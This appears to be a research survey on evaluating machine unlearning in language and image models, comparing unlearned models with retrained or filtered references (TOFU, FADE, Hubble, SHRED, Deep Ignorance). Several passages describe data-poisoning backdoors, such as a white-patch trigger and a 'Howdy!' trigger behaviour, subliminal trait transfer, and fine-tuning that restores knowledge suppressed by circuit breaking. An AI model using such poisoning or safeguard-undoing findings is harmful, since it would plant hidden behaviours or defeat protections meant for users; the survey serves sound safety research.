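Forget quality looks only at answers that someone wrote in advance. Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, show how misleading this can be. They applied gradient ascent to a Llama 3.1 8B model trained on TOFU, with the 40-question forget set. Forget quality, which they report as a logarithm, improved from −20.73 to −5.03, yet the model still reproduced some of the original answers word for word. When they replaced the paraphrases in the truth ratio with the original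 answers, the score dropped to −31.05. (They describe these as base-10 logarithms, which can't be right for 40 questions, since even two lists with no overlap would give a p-value of about 10⁻²³. The direction of the change is still clear.)

Their alternative, called FADE, compares the answers that the models actually generate. For each question it draws 100 answers from the reference and 100 from the unlearned model, and has both models compute the probability of every answer. Then

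FADE = average of log(p_ref ÷ p_unl) over the reference's answers + average of log(p_unl ÷ p_ref) over the unlearned model's answers.

Two identical models score zero. As the practical minimum, Cho and colleagues use the FADE between references trained with three different seeds.

No method reached this minimum on TOFU. Gradient ascent and GradDiff moved further from the reference as unlearning went on. NPO and a related method, which trains the model to prefer admitting ignorance, levelled off far from it. The contrast was sharper for image generators that had to unlearn the style of Monet, Picasso or Van Gogh. For Monet, two references differed by 0.27, and the original model was 84.4 from its reference. After unlearning with each of the four methods, the model was between 171.6 and 334.7 away. All four methods also moved the model further from its reference for the other two painters.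 One of them nevertheless had a perfect score from the benchmark's classifier, which only checks that the images no longer look like the forgotten style.

A model that was never trained on a fact usually answers with a plausible guess, and none of the unlearning methods restored that behaviour. When asked for the profession of the father of Hsiao Yun-Hwa, an invented author, a reference that never trained on the answer replies that he is a videographer, a dermatologist in Taipei or a massage therapist. It gives "videographer" a probability of about 0.3, while two other references give it about 0.06 and 0.002. After gradient ascent, the model repeats the word "narratives". The model trained to reply that it doesn't know often answers that the subject is beyond its understanding, and it gives "videographer" a probability of less than one in a million.

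FADE tests whether unlearning reproduced the retrained model, and on this evidence it didn't. But FADE doesn't measure how much knowledge remains. A model that has lost a fact but now refuses to guess would get a bad score. FADE also has no upper limit, and a few answers that one model gives almost no probability can dominate it.

### Closer in score, further away inside

Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026), in *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, asked the same question about models that answer multiple-choice questions on images. They fine-tuned three such models with *LoRA*, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the pretrained ones fixed, and chose 100 of the training questions as the forget set. The original models, fine-tuned on all the questions, answered 95–100% of the forget set correctly. The reference models, fine-tuned without the forget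 set, answered 77–85% of it correctly, because general knowledge and the retained questions were enough to answer most of it. Only the difference, about 15 to 21 points, came from training on the forget set.

Khan and colleagues then made 234 unlearned models using six methods and three learning rates. Of these, 170 kept at least 70% accuracy on the retain set. For each of the 170, they measured how far its accuracy was from the reference's on the forget set and on the retain set, and added the two differences. By this measure, 132 were closer to the reference than the original model was. But when they compared activations in a late layer, 159 of the 170 were further from the reference than the original was.

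The finding about activations needs some care because larger edits tend to increase the distance whatever their direction, as Khan and colleagues acknowledge. They also trained only one reference per setting, so nobody knows how far apart the activations of two references would be. The original and the reference share a seed, so their added weights probably had the same starting values, which could make the original look unusually close to the reference. A second reference trained with another seed might be further from the first than the original is.

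The results on learning rates are easier to interpret. At the lowest rate, methods with lower forget-set accuracy were generally closer to the reference. At the highest rate, this order reversed for one of the models. The method with the lowest accuracy was furthest from the reference because it had lowered forget-set accuracy too far and also reduced performance on the retain set. A ranking by forget-set accuracy can therefore depend on the learning rate the researcher chose.

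Researchers can also use a reference to find flaws in an experiment before any unlearning begins. Khan and colleagues required the original model to beat the reference by at least 15 points on the forget set, since otherwise there is too little to remove. One benchmark of invented people failed this check under their training settings. Another benchmark, MMBench, has 4,377 entries but only 1,175 different questions, so a random split leaves copies of about half the forget set in the retain set. When they changed the order of the answer options, the gap between the original model and the reference shrank to between 5 and 11 points for two of the three models. Those two models had mostly memorized particular questions and option orders, and had learned very little about the subject.

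One model was trained again with the options in varying order so that it would learn the content. Of the forget-set science questions that its unlearned versions got wrong in the original order, they answered 25% correctly in every other order, compared with only 6% for the reference. Here the comparison does show that unlearning had hidden knowledge instead of removing it, although the result comes from one model with one seed.

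### Two substitutes for the reference

In some experiments, researchers can get a reference without a second training run. In *RESTOR*, Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues (2024) took a pretrained model and trained it further on 3,000 passages containing false facts about 50 famous people, for example that Nelson Mandela was born in the United States. The reference is a copy of the model from before this step, which was not trained on the false passages. Good unlearning should therefore bring back the correct answers as well as remove the false ones.

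This makes refusals and gibberish count as failures. Gradient ascent removed the false facts but struggled to restore the true ones, while NPO restored most of them, except those the model couldn't reliably produce to begin with. Earlier benchmarks had found the two methods comparable. The design depends on the model learning only the false passages in the second stage and nothing afterward, so unlearning only has to undo one recent step. A false claim learned midway through pretraining would be followed by trillions of tokens of further training.

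*Machine Unlearning of Pre-trained Large Language Models* proposed a substitute for retraining in 2024, called *approximate retraining*, for unlearning pretraining text. Its authors asked several companies for pretraining data, and only the developers of Yi-6B provided a sample. They chose 500 scientific papers, 2,000 code files and 100 books from it as forget sets, and collected newer texts of the same kinds, which the model couldn't have trained on. Removing a few hundred documents from a huge corpus should hardly change how well a model handles scientific papers in general, so a retrained model should find the removed papers about as predictable as the original model finds new ones.

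The measure is *perplexity*, the exponential of the average loss, which is lower for more predictable text. On scientific papers, the original model had a perplexity of 3.65 on the forget set and 3.69 on new papers, so there was almost nothing to unlearn. The gaps between the forget set and new text were larger for code (2.40 and 3.42) and books (7.62 and 10.11). The perplexities on new text become the targets for unlearning.

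The estimate can be wrong in either direction. New texts may be harder for reasons unrelated to training, such as recent topics or new software libraries, which would set the target too high. Removed texts may also have copies, quotations or reviews elsewhere in the corpus, most likely if they are well-known books, so a retrained model would do better on them than on new texts.

Hitting the target also proves little, because the experimenters adjusted the learning rate until each method came close to it. For code, gradient ascent reached a perplexity of 3.53, near the target of 3.42, but the model still predicted 78.2% of the next tokens correctly, compared with an estimated 72.9% for a retrained model. A membership test also separated the forget set from new code with an AUC of 0.74, where 0.5 would mean guessing. Approximate retraining gives a rough average to aim for, which is better than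 "as low as possible", but it doesn't produce a model whose answers or activations researchers could examine.

*Deciphering the Impact of Pretraining Data on Large Language Models* (2024) uses a cruder target, on the grounds that text a model has never trained on is hard to find. It stops unlearning once the model predicts a corpus about as poorly as the original model predicted a randomized version of it. This probably overshoots, because a model pretrained without any C programs would still know other programming languages and would find real C code much easier to predict than scrambled C code.

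### What a fine-tuning reference cannot represent

Maini and colleagues restricted TOFU to knowledge from fine-tuning to have complete control over the model's exposure to it. They had in mind a private person who appears in a single Wikipedia article, and the design is a reasonable approximation of that case. But pretraining may include such an article only once among trillions of tokens, while TOFU's fine-tuning goes through each answer five times at the very end of training.

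The approximation is much worse for a subject like virology, which a model learns from many differently worded documents throughout pretraining. The model also learns chemistry, statistics and how to read a scientific argument from these documents, so a reference pretrained without them might be worse at all of these. Such losses don't appear in a reference that repeats only fine-tuning, so it can't be used to determine how much ordinary biology a model should lose along with the dangerous part, which WMDP left open.

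Shared pretraining also allows some comparisons that would otherwise be meaningless. Khan and colleagues can subtract one model's activations from another's because both started from the same weights. Two models pretrained from different random starts may represent the same fact along different directions, so their activations could be far apart even if both models encoded exactly the same facts.

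Unlearning may not always be easier after fine-tuning. Khan and colleagues suggest that it may be, and this seems likely for a subject that appears throughout pretraining. But five passes over a short text can leave a much stronger trace than pretraining leaves of an individual document, as the nearly equal perplexities for Yi-6B's scientific papers suggest. Results on TOFU could therefore make one obscure document look harder to remove than it is, and a subject look easier. Researchers can test the first case in pretraining itself with Hubble, a family of models pretrained with and without inserted texts.

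## Should the reference model lack the listed documents or the whole subject?

For TOFU, the two choices are the same, because the forget set holds all the training data about each invented author. WMDP's biology forget set is only a sample of papers, and the aim is to remove knowledge that many other documents also contain. The standard could therefore be a model retrained without the listed papers or one retrained without the whole subject. An unlearning method that matches one of these models may be far from the other.

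### Untraining and unlearning

Triantafillou and colleagues call the two goals *untraining*, which removes the effect of particular examples, and *unlearning*, which removes the whole concept or behaviour that the examples represent. The names follow the usual distinction between training, which lowers a model's error on a finite set of examples, and learning, which lowers it on everything of the same kind.

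Let S be the listed forget set (F in the earlier formulas), and let S-full be every example in the training data that shows the behaviour. With training data D and training procedure A, the targets are:

- for untraining, a model indistinguishable in distribution from A(D∖S)
- for unlearning, a model indistinguishable in distribution from A(D∖S-full)

The untraining target is the established (ε, δ) definition. Untraining and unlearning procedures both receive only S, the listed examples, so an unlearning method has to generalize from these to the unlisted ones. If S contains every example of the subject, as on TOFU, the two targets are the same.

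Suppose a corpus contains 10,000 articles on a family of viruses, and a developer lists ten of them for unlearning. The original model answers 80% of questions about these viruses correctly. A model retrained without the ten articles would also score about 80%, because it would still learn from the other 9,990. A model retrained without all 10,000 would have to rely on general biology, and might score 35%. The developer can therefore leave the model almost as it is to unlearn the ten articles, but has to lower its score by 45 points to unlearn the subject. Removing the ten articles would probably change the score less than retraining with a different random seed, so even a full retraining would reveal little about their effect.

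There are exceptions, such as a detail that appears in only one of the ten articles. Feldman's memorization score covers this case, since it measures how much training on an item helps the model with that same item. Triantafillou and colleagues also use *cross-influence*, a measure that Kulynych and colleagues defined in 2025, of how much training on item i helps with a different item j:

xinf(i, j) = Pr[A(D) is right on j] − Pr[A(D∖{i}) is right on j].

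If training on the listed articles had little effect on the model, untraining them changes almost nothing. If it mainly helped the model predict those same articles, the model gets worse at them and keeps its other abilities. If the articles also have high cross-influence, meaning that training on them helped the model predict other texts, the model gets worse at those texts too.

Untraining and unlearning can require very different changes to a model trained with differential privacy. Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the model, so untraining a single record requires no change. (The guarantee weakens for larger forget sets. If ε = 0.1 for one record, then ε = 1 for ten records, and the factor e^ε rises from 1.1 to 2.7.) But the model can still learn virology from thousands of articles together, and unlearning virology would require a large change.

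### Experiments with incomplete lists

In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) pretrained a model again without listed text. They first trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of web text, then looked for training passages that a model could complete word for word, producing the next 25 tokens from the first 25. The model with 1.6 billion parameters had memorized 151,598 such passages. They deleted all exact copies of these passages and pretrained again from scratch, and the new model still completed about 40% of them.

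Near-copies explained every surviving passage that the researchers traced in the corpus. When they also deleted any stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with a listed passage, the share of passages that the retrained model could still complete fell from 40% to about 1%, and more of what remained was predictable text, such as counting in Roman numerals. By the untraining standard, an unlearned model should complete the 40% too, because the retrained model does. A publisher who wants the model to stop reciting a text would have to list its near-copies as well.

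Incomplete lists matter even more when someone has tampered with the data. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) added a small white patch to some training images and relabelled them all as one class, so that the classifier learned to assign that class to any image with the patch. When they altered 1% of the training data, retraining didn't remove this effect even if the developer had found and excluded 80% of the altered images. In a dataset of 50,000 images, that would leave 100 altered ones. Goel and colleagues conclude that retraining without the listed data "ceases to be a gold standard" in this setting.

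One post-hoc method, selective synaptic dampening, did better than retraining. It shrinks the weights that matter disproportionately for the forget set, and it removed the effect of the patch when the developer had found only 10% of the altered images. It failed completely in a test where the researchers had swapped labels between two classes, and it lowered overall accuracy on the poisoned data. The first result still shows that unlearning from a partial list is sometimes possible, and that a method can come closer to A(D∖S-full) than retraining without S does.

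In *The Erasure Illusion*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether forgetting in language models extends beyond the listed text. They generated new sentences that become more probable under a model after brief training on the forget set, and altered them to be less similar to that set. They then applied the unlearning methods NPO or RMU and compared seven measures of forgetting on the original and derived text. In 61.1% of cases the two results differed by more than half a standard deviation, and the derived text mostly looked less forgotten. For example, a model could appear to have forgotten a novel but not fan fiction based on it. Jia and colleagues had no retrained model for comparison, so they could not tell how well a model that had never trained on the novel would handle the fan fiction.

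### Which reference suits which purpose

A filtered model approximates A(D∖S-full), which makes it suitable for safety work. A developer who doesn't want a model to help someone modify a virus doesn't care which papers the knowledge came from. Comparing with a model retrained without ten of the 10,000 virus articles would be useless, because the original model would pass unchanged. Membership inference on the listed articles is also the wrong test, as Triantafillou and colleagues point out, since a model can show no trace of those ten and still retain knowledge of the subject from the rest.

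When one person asks for their data to be deleted, the right reference is a model retrained without that data, not the filtered model. Suppose a woman asks a company to remove her blog about living with multiple sclerosis. A filter for the disease would also remove neurology textbooks and the blogs of patients who made no such request. An unlearned model that matched the filtered one would have lost a great deal that has nothing to do with her blog.

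*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2024) takes a similar view of requests based on lack of consent. Removing the person's own examples may be enough, even if the model can still infer things about her from data that other people agreed to share. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) considers privacy and legal compliance the most viable use of unlearning, because the data points are specific and identifiable. The list of data to remove can still be hard to draw up. With photographs, for example, someone has to decide whether to remove family pictures and pictures where the person is only in the background (Cooper and colleagues, 2024).

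Copyright requests can concern either listed documents or a whole subject. Triantafillou and colleagues classify removing particular Harry Potter sentences from a model as untraining, and removing an artist's style as unlearning.

The choice of reference also determines how far a model moves from the reference by refusing to answer. Cong, Song and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Remain After Forgetting?*, consider answers that appear in the forget set but that the retained data also support. If the retrained model gives these answers probability ρ and the unlearned model gives them at most α, the *total variation distance* between the two models is at least ρ − α. This distance is the largest difference in the probability the models give to any set of answers. In the virus example, suppose an unlearning method lowers the probability of a correct answer to 0.05. The distance to the model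 retrained without the ten articles, which gives the answer probability 0.80, is then at least 0.75. The distance to the model retrained without the subject, which gives it 0.35, could be as low as 0.30. Suppressing answers can therefore bring a model much closer to one that lacks the subject than to one that lacks only the articles, though still not very close.

### Derived capabilities

Untraining a listed set can also require a large change. Yoon and colleagues use the term *derived capability* for a competence that plausibly comes from training on the forget set and extends beyond its examples. In their main case, a developer trained without permission on step-by-step mathematical solutions generated by another company's model. That company's terms may forbid using the solutions to train a competitor. The developer knows exactly which files it used, so the forget set is precise, but the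 benefit may extend to all kinds of mathematics.

Suppose the model solves 70% of new competition problems, a model retrained without the solutions in the unauthorized files would solve 55%, and one trained without any mathematics would solve almost none. Unlearning should therefore bring the model to 55%. If it still solves 70%, it has kept the benefit of those files, even if it refuses every question taken from them. A model that can no longer do mathematics has also lost what it learned from legitimate textbooks.

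Yoon and colleagues accept that the unlearned model has to get worse at mathematics. They say a method that preserves the extra 15 points may be useful, but it isn't machine unlearning.

They treat poisoning as another derived capability, because an attacker adds the poisoned examples to change how the model behaves on other inputs. They cite experiments in which existing unlearning methods often failed to remove the induced behaviour even when the forget set contained only poisoned samples. A more complete list would therefore not be enough to make these methods work.

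### The dispute over the word

Triantafillou and colleagues and Yoon and colleagues agree that researchers have confused two goals, but each group reserves the word "unlearning" for a different one. Yoon and colleagues would use "machine unlearning" only for what Triantafillou and colleagues call untraining. Yoon and colleagues argue that a dataset and a forget set determine the target, whatever anyone would like the model to do. A request to remove harmful behaviour has no such target until someone sets a policy. Even a method that uses a map of related facts requires someone to decide how far the removal should spread.

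Many researchers use "unlearning" more broadly. Barez and colleagues define unlearning for AI safety as making a system forget knowledge or behaviours that the forget set illustrates. In *SoK*, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) distinguish methods intended to remove knowledge from those intended only to suppress it, but call both unlearning. They suggest that data protection law may require removal, while suppression may be enough for harmful knowledge. The broad usage fits the ordinary meaning of "unlearn" and covers work that matters for safety and often doesn't need access to the training data.

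Yoon and colleagues grant that this work is valuable, but they object that using the word "unlearning" for both goals allows a paper to present its goal as deleting data and then report only that the model has stopped answering. They would accept "data unlearning" and "behaviour unlearning" as labels if each came with a fixed guarantee and baseline. Triantafillou and colleagues are more doubtful about a similar pair, "data unlearning" and "concept unlearning", because it is unclear whether the labels describe a method's input or its result. Giving a method the same ten articles might change nothing, remove one article, or remove a whole concept.

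Another objection is that a retrained model may behave in ways people don't want. It may invent an answer when it lacks information, or answer correctly because another source in the corpus contains the answer. Yoon and colleagues reply that both are expected results of removing only the forget set, and that a developer who wants the model to abstain has a different goal. The definition by Barez and colleagues also sets a different goal, since it requires the system to retain none of the knowledge in the forget set, although even a model pretrained without the subject could work out some of that knowledge.

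The two definitions conflict only when S-full has not been listed and the method has to infer it from examples. If someone lists every document in S-full, the list is a precise forget set, and a model retrained without those documents is a valid reference under both definitions. A filter produces such a list. Its designers decide as a matter of policy what to flag, but after that the comparison concerns a fixed set of documents.

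### Where the whole subject has no clear edge

Writing down S-full can be difficult because the listed examples don't determine the subject. Ten articles on how bird flu spreads between mammals could represent bird flu, virology or biology. Cooper and colleagues call the trade-offs "difficult, if not arbitrary" and illustrate them with Spiderman. If a developer removes only the copyrighted images, photographs of people dressed as Spiderman for Halloween remain. Removing everything about comic books, spiders, and the colours red and blue would take out far too much. They also cite CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on images with Creative Commons licences. It can still draw a recognizable Mickey Mouse because the data include personal photographs that show the character.

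Whole documents may also be the wrong unit. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that unwanted text often appears inside otherwise harmless documents, so removing whole documents loses good data. It also mentions that an early language model had some basic ability in French although its training data seemed to contain no French.

Sometimes no document states the fact the model should lack. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested whether models can infer such a fact from evidence spread across many training documents. In one experiment, a model worked out that an unnamed city was Paris. In another, models trained only on input-output pairs from a function could state the function. Barez and colleagues expect the same problem with hazardous knowledge, since a model that has lost a chemical synthesis might reconstruct it from harmless chemistry. If S-full includes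 every document that could help with such an inference, it may include most of the field.

The responsible examples may have no visible connection with the behaviour. In *subliminal learning*, a model picks up a trait from data that seem unrelated to it. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, trained a "teacher" model to prefer a certain animal and had it write short lists of numbers. "Student" models fine-tuned on the numbers then named that animal as their favourite more often. A search of the students' fine-tuning data for text about animals would find nothing to remove.

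Weckbecker and colleagues therefore tried to identify the responsible examples by estimating how much each one had influenced the model. When the target was dogs, the 30% of examples that one method ranked highest were enough to reproduce the full effect in one model. The same method was much worse at separating influential from uninfluential examples for elephants, and in another model, ranking whole examples was almost useless for every target except dogs. For now, developers can't rely on these estimates to find S-full when the content gives no clue.

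General skills may have no S-full. Triantafillou and colleagues exclude such skills from their definition, giving the example of detecting edges in images, which a model could learn from almost any photographs. Planning and persuasion are probably similar for a language model, because so much ordinary text involves them. Virology is an easier case because it has its own journals, textbooks and vocabulary. Hacking draws more heavily on ordinary programming, so a filtered model is likely to be a clearer reference for dangerous biology than for cyberattacks.

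## How do unlearning methods compare with a model pretrained without the inserted text?

To test unlearning on text from pretraining, researchers need two models pretrained in the same way, one with the forget set and one without it. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) released several such pairs in *HUBBLE*, with up to 8 billion parameters. These are the nearest public equivalent of a retrained reference for pretraining. When the researchers tried three unlearning methods on their largest model, none matched the reference on the forget set without also damaging the model's memory of similar texts that it should have kept.

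### The same corpus with and without extra texts

Hubble's *standard* models train on DCLM, a public corpus of English web text. The *perturbed* models train on the same text in nearly the same order, with extra texts inserted. Both kinds come in two sizes (1 and 8 billion parameters) and two training lengths (100 and 500 billion tokens), for a total of eight main models. The inserted texts include 1,000-character passages from Project Gutenberg books, biographies of invented people, chat logs and benchmark questions. The biographies follow a template with details such as birthplace, university and email address.

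The researchers insert each text between two documents in a training sequence, then trim the sequence back to its original length. The insertions total 79.9 million tokens, or 0.016% of the larger corpus. The perturbed models do about as well as the standard ones on general benchmarks.

The standard model would be a poor reference if the web text already contained the inserted passages, so Wei and colleagues searched for overlaps before training. They looked for a complete match for inserted texts of up to 40 tokens, and for a matching stretch half as long as the text for longer ones. They deleted 7,540 web documents, less than 0.002% of the total. When a benchmark question matched, they dropped the question instead, because benchmark questions are so short that deleting the matches could remove many unrelated documents. The search finds only word-for-word overlaps, so a page that retells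 a scene from a novel would stay in the corpus. This matters less for the biographies, which describe invented people.

Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens took 7,620 GPU-hours, or about five days on 64 GPUs. At the same rate, 500 billion tokens would take about 38,000 GPU-hours per model. But one pair of models can serve many studies, because a single training run contains many possible forget sets. To check that the kinds of inserted text don't interfere with each other, Wei and colleagues trained three smaller models, each with only one kind (copyright, privacy or test questions). Each behaved like the full perturbed model on its own kind of text.

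### Why the number of copies is random

In an ordinary corpus, it is hard to tell whether a model can recite a sentence because the sentence appeared hundreds of times or because it is easy to predict. Wei and colleagues avoided this problem by randomly assigning each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, with fewer levels for smaller datasets. The groups otherwise differ only by chance, so if the model predicts the texts with 256 copies much better than those with none, the copies are the cause. The texts with no copies also show roughly how well the model would have predicted the others without training on them.

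The standard model allows a second comparison, on exactly the same texts. A membership inference test that uses only the loss shows why this comparison is useful. The table gives the AUC for distinguishing inserted Gutenberg passages from those with no copies, using the 8-billion-parameter models trained on 500 billion tokens. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to random guessing.

| Copies in the perturbed corpus | Perturbed model | Standard model |
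|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.539 | 0.522 |
| 4 | 0.556 | 0.486 |
| 16 | 0.732 | 0.495 |
| 64 | 0.996 | 0.540 |
| 256 | 1.000 | 0.545 |

The standard model trained on none of these passages, so its scores differ from 0.5 because of chance differences between the groups. For passages inserted once, those differences account for more than half of the perturbed model's small advantage over guessing. By this test, a passage that appears once in 500 billion tokens leaves almost nothing for unlearning to remove, although a more sensitive test might find more.

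Memorization also depends on when the texts are inserted. Wei and colleagues trained additional 1-billion-parameter models with the inserted texts confined to one part of training. The model trained on them only in the first quarter no longer showed memorization at the end, while the one trained on them only in the last quarter memorized more than the ordinary perturbed model. TOFU and MUSE add their forget sets after pretraining, so models probably memorize those sets more strongly than they would an obscure document in their pretraining data.

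### Three unlearning methods against the standard model

Wei and colleagues tested unlearning on the perturbed 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens. They ran separate tests on passages from little-read Gutenberg books and on the invented biographies. For each test, they divided the texts inserted 256 times into two equal groups. *Unlearn* is the forget set, and *Keep* is the group the model should retain. A third group, *Unseen*, consists of texts that were never inserted.

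The score for a passage is its log-likelihood, averaged over the length of the text. For the biographies, the model reads the text up to a certain detail and then has to pick the right detail from a list, usually of ten candidates. After unlearning, the model should score like the standard model on Unlearn and like the perturbed model on Keep and Unseen. This is demanding because a method has to remove one person's email address while leaving another's in place, even though both come from the same template.

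The three methods were RMU, Representation Rerouting (the circuit-breaking method) and SatImp (Saturation-Importance), which reweights the loss on the forget texts. RMU trained three layers, and SatImp trained all the weights. The retain set was WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Wei and colleagues searched over a grid of settings for each method, with 54 combinations for RMU, 18 for SatImp and 8 for Representation Rerouting, so the comparison between methods is a little uneven.

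None of the three methods reached the desired result, though SatImp came closest. All three moved the model towards the standard one on every group of texts, so it lost much of its knowledge of Keep along with Unlearn and got worse on Unseen. Wei and colleagues conclude that the methods still erase knowledge of what all texts of that kind have in common, when they should remove only the selected examples.

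The scores appear only in plots, so the values here are approximate, and the ranges include badly chosen settings. With WikiText as the retain set, accuracy on Unseen biographies ranged from about 35% down to about 10%, which is close to chance with ten candidates. The worst settings therefore destroyed even the model's ability to guess a likely birthplace from a nationality. On the Gutenberg passages in Unlearn, the average log-likelihood fell as low as about −20, while passages that the model had never trained on started at around −4. A retrained model would find the forget passages about as predictable as other unseen passages, so −20 is far below the target.

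Wei and colleagues also tried using Keep itself as the retain set, which limited the damage. Scores on Keep passages stayed above about −4 or fell slightly below it, whereas some had previously fallen to around −20, and accuracy on Unseen biographies stayed above 30%. But scores on Unseen passages still fell to about −9 in some settings, and no method met the targets for both Keep and Unseen. When a method trains on Keep, good scores on Keep may just reflect the extra training, so only Unseen provides an independent check for damage.

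### The standard model also lacks the texts to be kept

The exact retrained reference for this test would be a model trained on everything except Unlearn, but the standard model lacks every inserted text, including Keep. Wei and colleagues therefore take the target score for Unlearn from one model and the target scores for Keep and Unseen from another. This works for comparing scores, but no single model has all the target scores, so researchers can't examine a reference model's activations or fine-tune it in a relearning test.

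The combined target is also probably slightly wrong for the biographies. The perturbed model gives higher probability than the standard model to biographies with no copies, because it has learned the template from the others. A model retrained without Unlearn would have learned the template too. Suppose the perturbed model picks the right detail for 35% of unseen people and the standard model for 30%. The retrained model should then score about 35% on Unlearn, and a method that lowers the score to 30% has removed too much. Because the assignment was random, the perturbed model's score on Unseen is a better target for Unlearn, and it requires no further training. For passages from unrelated books, the difference between the two targets should be small.

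Another weakness is that each main combination of size, data and training length has only one run. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) measured how much a reference can vary, in experiments that added invented facts to small and medium-sized open models by continuing their pretraining. Rebuilding the reference shifted the scores for individual facts by up to 0.93 nats at the 90th percentile, a factor of about 2.5 in probability. In the least stable family of models, the shift was 2.92 nats, a factor of more than 18. Averages over many texts vary much less. This variation could explain a small difference on a single passage, but not damage as large as Hubble's worst cases.

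### A later method that matches the reference on the forget set

A more recent method, from *SHRED* (Hu, Rostami and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with Hubble, gets much closer to the standard model on the texts to be forgotten. It is based on the observation that a memorized text mixes specific information with ordinary language. It finds the tokens to which the model assigns the lowest probability, which tend to be details such as names and dates. It then trains the model to stop producing those tokens while keeping its original predictions at all other positions. The method doesn't require a retain set.

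The test on Hubble's biographies measured how much the model's continuation of a text overlapped with the original, with a score of 1 meaning a perfect match. MMLU measured general ability.

| Model | Overlap with forget texts | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbed model | 1.000 | 50.1 |
| Standard model | 0.119 | 51.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.394 | 50.3 |
| NPO with retain-set training | 0.964 | 50.3 |
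| RMU with retain-set training | 0.850 | 50.9 |
| SHRED | 0.113 | 51.2 |

SHRED is within 0.006 of the standard model, while RMU leaves most of the text in place. However, MMLU is weak evidence of whether the model still knows other people's biographies, and damage to that knowledge was the main failure in Hubble's own test. MMLU is also an awkward choice for these models because Wei and colleagues inserted some of its questions, with answers, into the perturbed corpus. A method could lower the score by removing those memorized answers without making the model less able.

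The results on Gutenberg passages are much less informative. The perturbed model scored 0.197 and the standard model 0.169, so there was little to remove by this measure. SHRED and plain gradient ascent both scored 0.176.

### Other open models with known insertions

The Pythia and OLMo language models are well suited to the same kind of experiment because their training data is public, but some recent unlearning studies that use them add the forget set only after pretraining. *Randomized Antipodal Search Done Right for Data Pareto Improvement of LLM Unlearning* (2026) uses OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-2.8B because their open corpora let the researchers confirm that the unlearning targets were absent from pretraining. One target is a habit of answering with science fiction whenever a prompt starts with "Howdy!".

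*Revisiting the Past* (2025) uses OLMo's saved checkpoints, which are copies of the model from earlier in training, to help remove TOFU's fictitious authors from a later version of OLMo-2-7B. It gets good results even with checkpoints from long before the model trained on those authors. An early checkpoint hasn't been trained on the forget set, but it may also lack around 3.5 trillion tokens of ordinary training, so it can't serve as a retrained reference.

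Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, come closer to Hubble's design. They retrained OLMo-2-1B from scratch on 210 billion tokens and ran ten experiments at once by changing 1.8% of the data. One experiment added MUSE's news articles to the pretraining data. The comparison model is the original OLMo-2-1B, which shares the new model's learning-rate schedule for the first 90,000 of 100,000 steps. Tests found negligible interactions between the experiments. The same run also replicated Liu and colleagues' finding that a model can complete passages that never appear verbatim in its training data. The new model could complete 74.4% of such passages word for word.

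*LACUNA* (2026) continues the pretraining of models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on personal data about invented people, and allows that data to change only selected weights. Researchers therefore know where in the model the inserted information is, as well as which texts contained it. Unlearning methods that did well when judged by the model's output were poor at targeting those weights. Confining knowledge to chosen weights is artificial, so this result may not predict exactly what happens in an ordinary model, but comparing models' answers can't show whether a method changes the weights that hold the information.

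### From isolated texts to whole subjects

Hubble's biographies differ from the many documents from which a model learns virology. No other page mentions the invented people, and each biography to be forgotten appears 256 times in identical wording.

In another Hubble experiment, Wei and colleagues trained models on varied paraphrases of each biography instead of exact copies. When a question gave all but one of a person's details, the 8-billion-parameter model picked the missing one 89% of the time, compared with 100% after training on exact copies. But when the question gave only the person's name, the model trained on paraphrases did better for heavily repeated biographies. Varied wording seems to produce knowledge that the model can use in more situations. That knowledge may also be harder to remove, but the unlearning test doesn't show whether it is, because it used only the model trained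 on exact copies.

How much collateral damage unlearning should cause also depends on what the model is meant to forget. Forgetting one invented person should barely affect the model's other knowledge, so nearly all damage to other biographies in Hubble can count as an error. Forgetting a whole subject should probably damage some related knowledge, and researchers need a model pretrained without the subject to find out how much.

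## How do unlearning-style safeguards compare with a model pretrained on filtered data?

In *Deep Ignorance* (August 2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered texts related to biological threats out of a large corpus and pretrained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. For comparison, they trained another model on the unfiltered corpus and applied circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's activations on harmful texts. The filtered and circuit-broken models had similar test scores at first, but further fine-tuning quickly restored knowledge of biological threats in the circuit-broken models and had far less effect on the filtered ones.

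### A word list, then a classifier

O'Brien and colleagues started building the filter from WMDP's biology papers, which include 24,453 on hazardous topics (the forget set) and 66,360 on general biology. They set aside 15,231 of the hazardous-topic papers for this purpose and had Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model, extract technical terms from them. The same model then checked that each term was relevant to biological risk on its own. They kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences were in the hazardous papers, which left a list of 6,178 terms. The list flags any document that contains two or more.

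In the two-stage version of the filter, a small classifier then reviews the flagged documents. The WMDP papers are nearly all scientific articles, but the same facts can appear in a news story or a lecture, so O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles. They also added web pages that Llama had labelled, which brought the classifier's training set to 198,184 documents. The classifier scores a long document in pieces and removes it if any piece scores above a threshold.

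Filtering with the word list alone is stricter because it removes every flagged document. On a labelled test set, the list flagged 98% of the documents on hazardous topics, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were about those topics.

The two main filters, the *strong filter* and the *weak filter*, differ only in *annealing*, a final stage of training with a refreshed learning rate and more high-quality text. Before annealing, both use the word list alone and remove 8.42% of the pretraining documents. In annealing, the strong filter still uses the word list alone and removes 9.36% of documents, while the weak filter adds the classifier and removes 4.96%.

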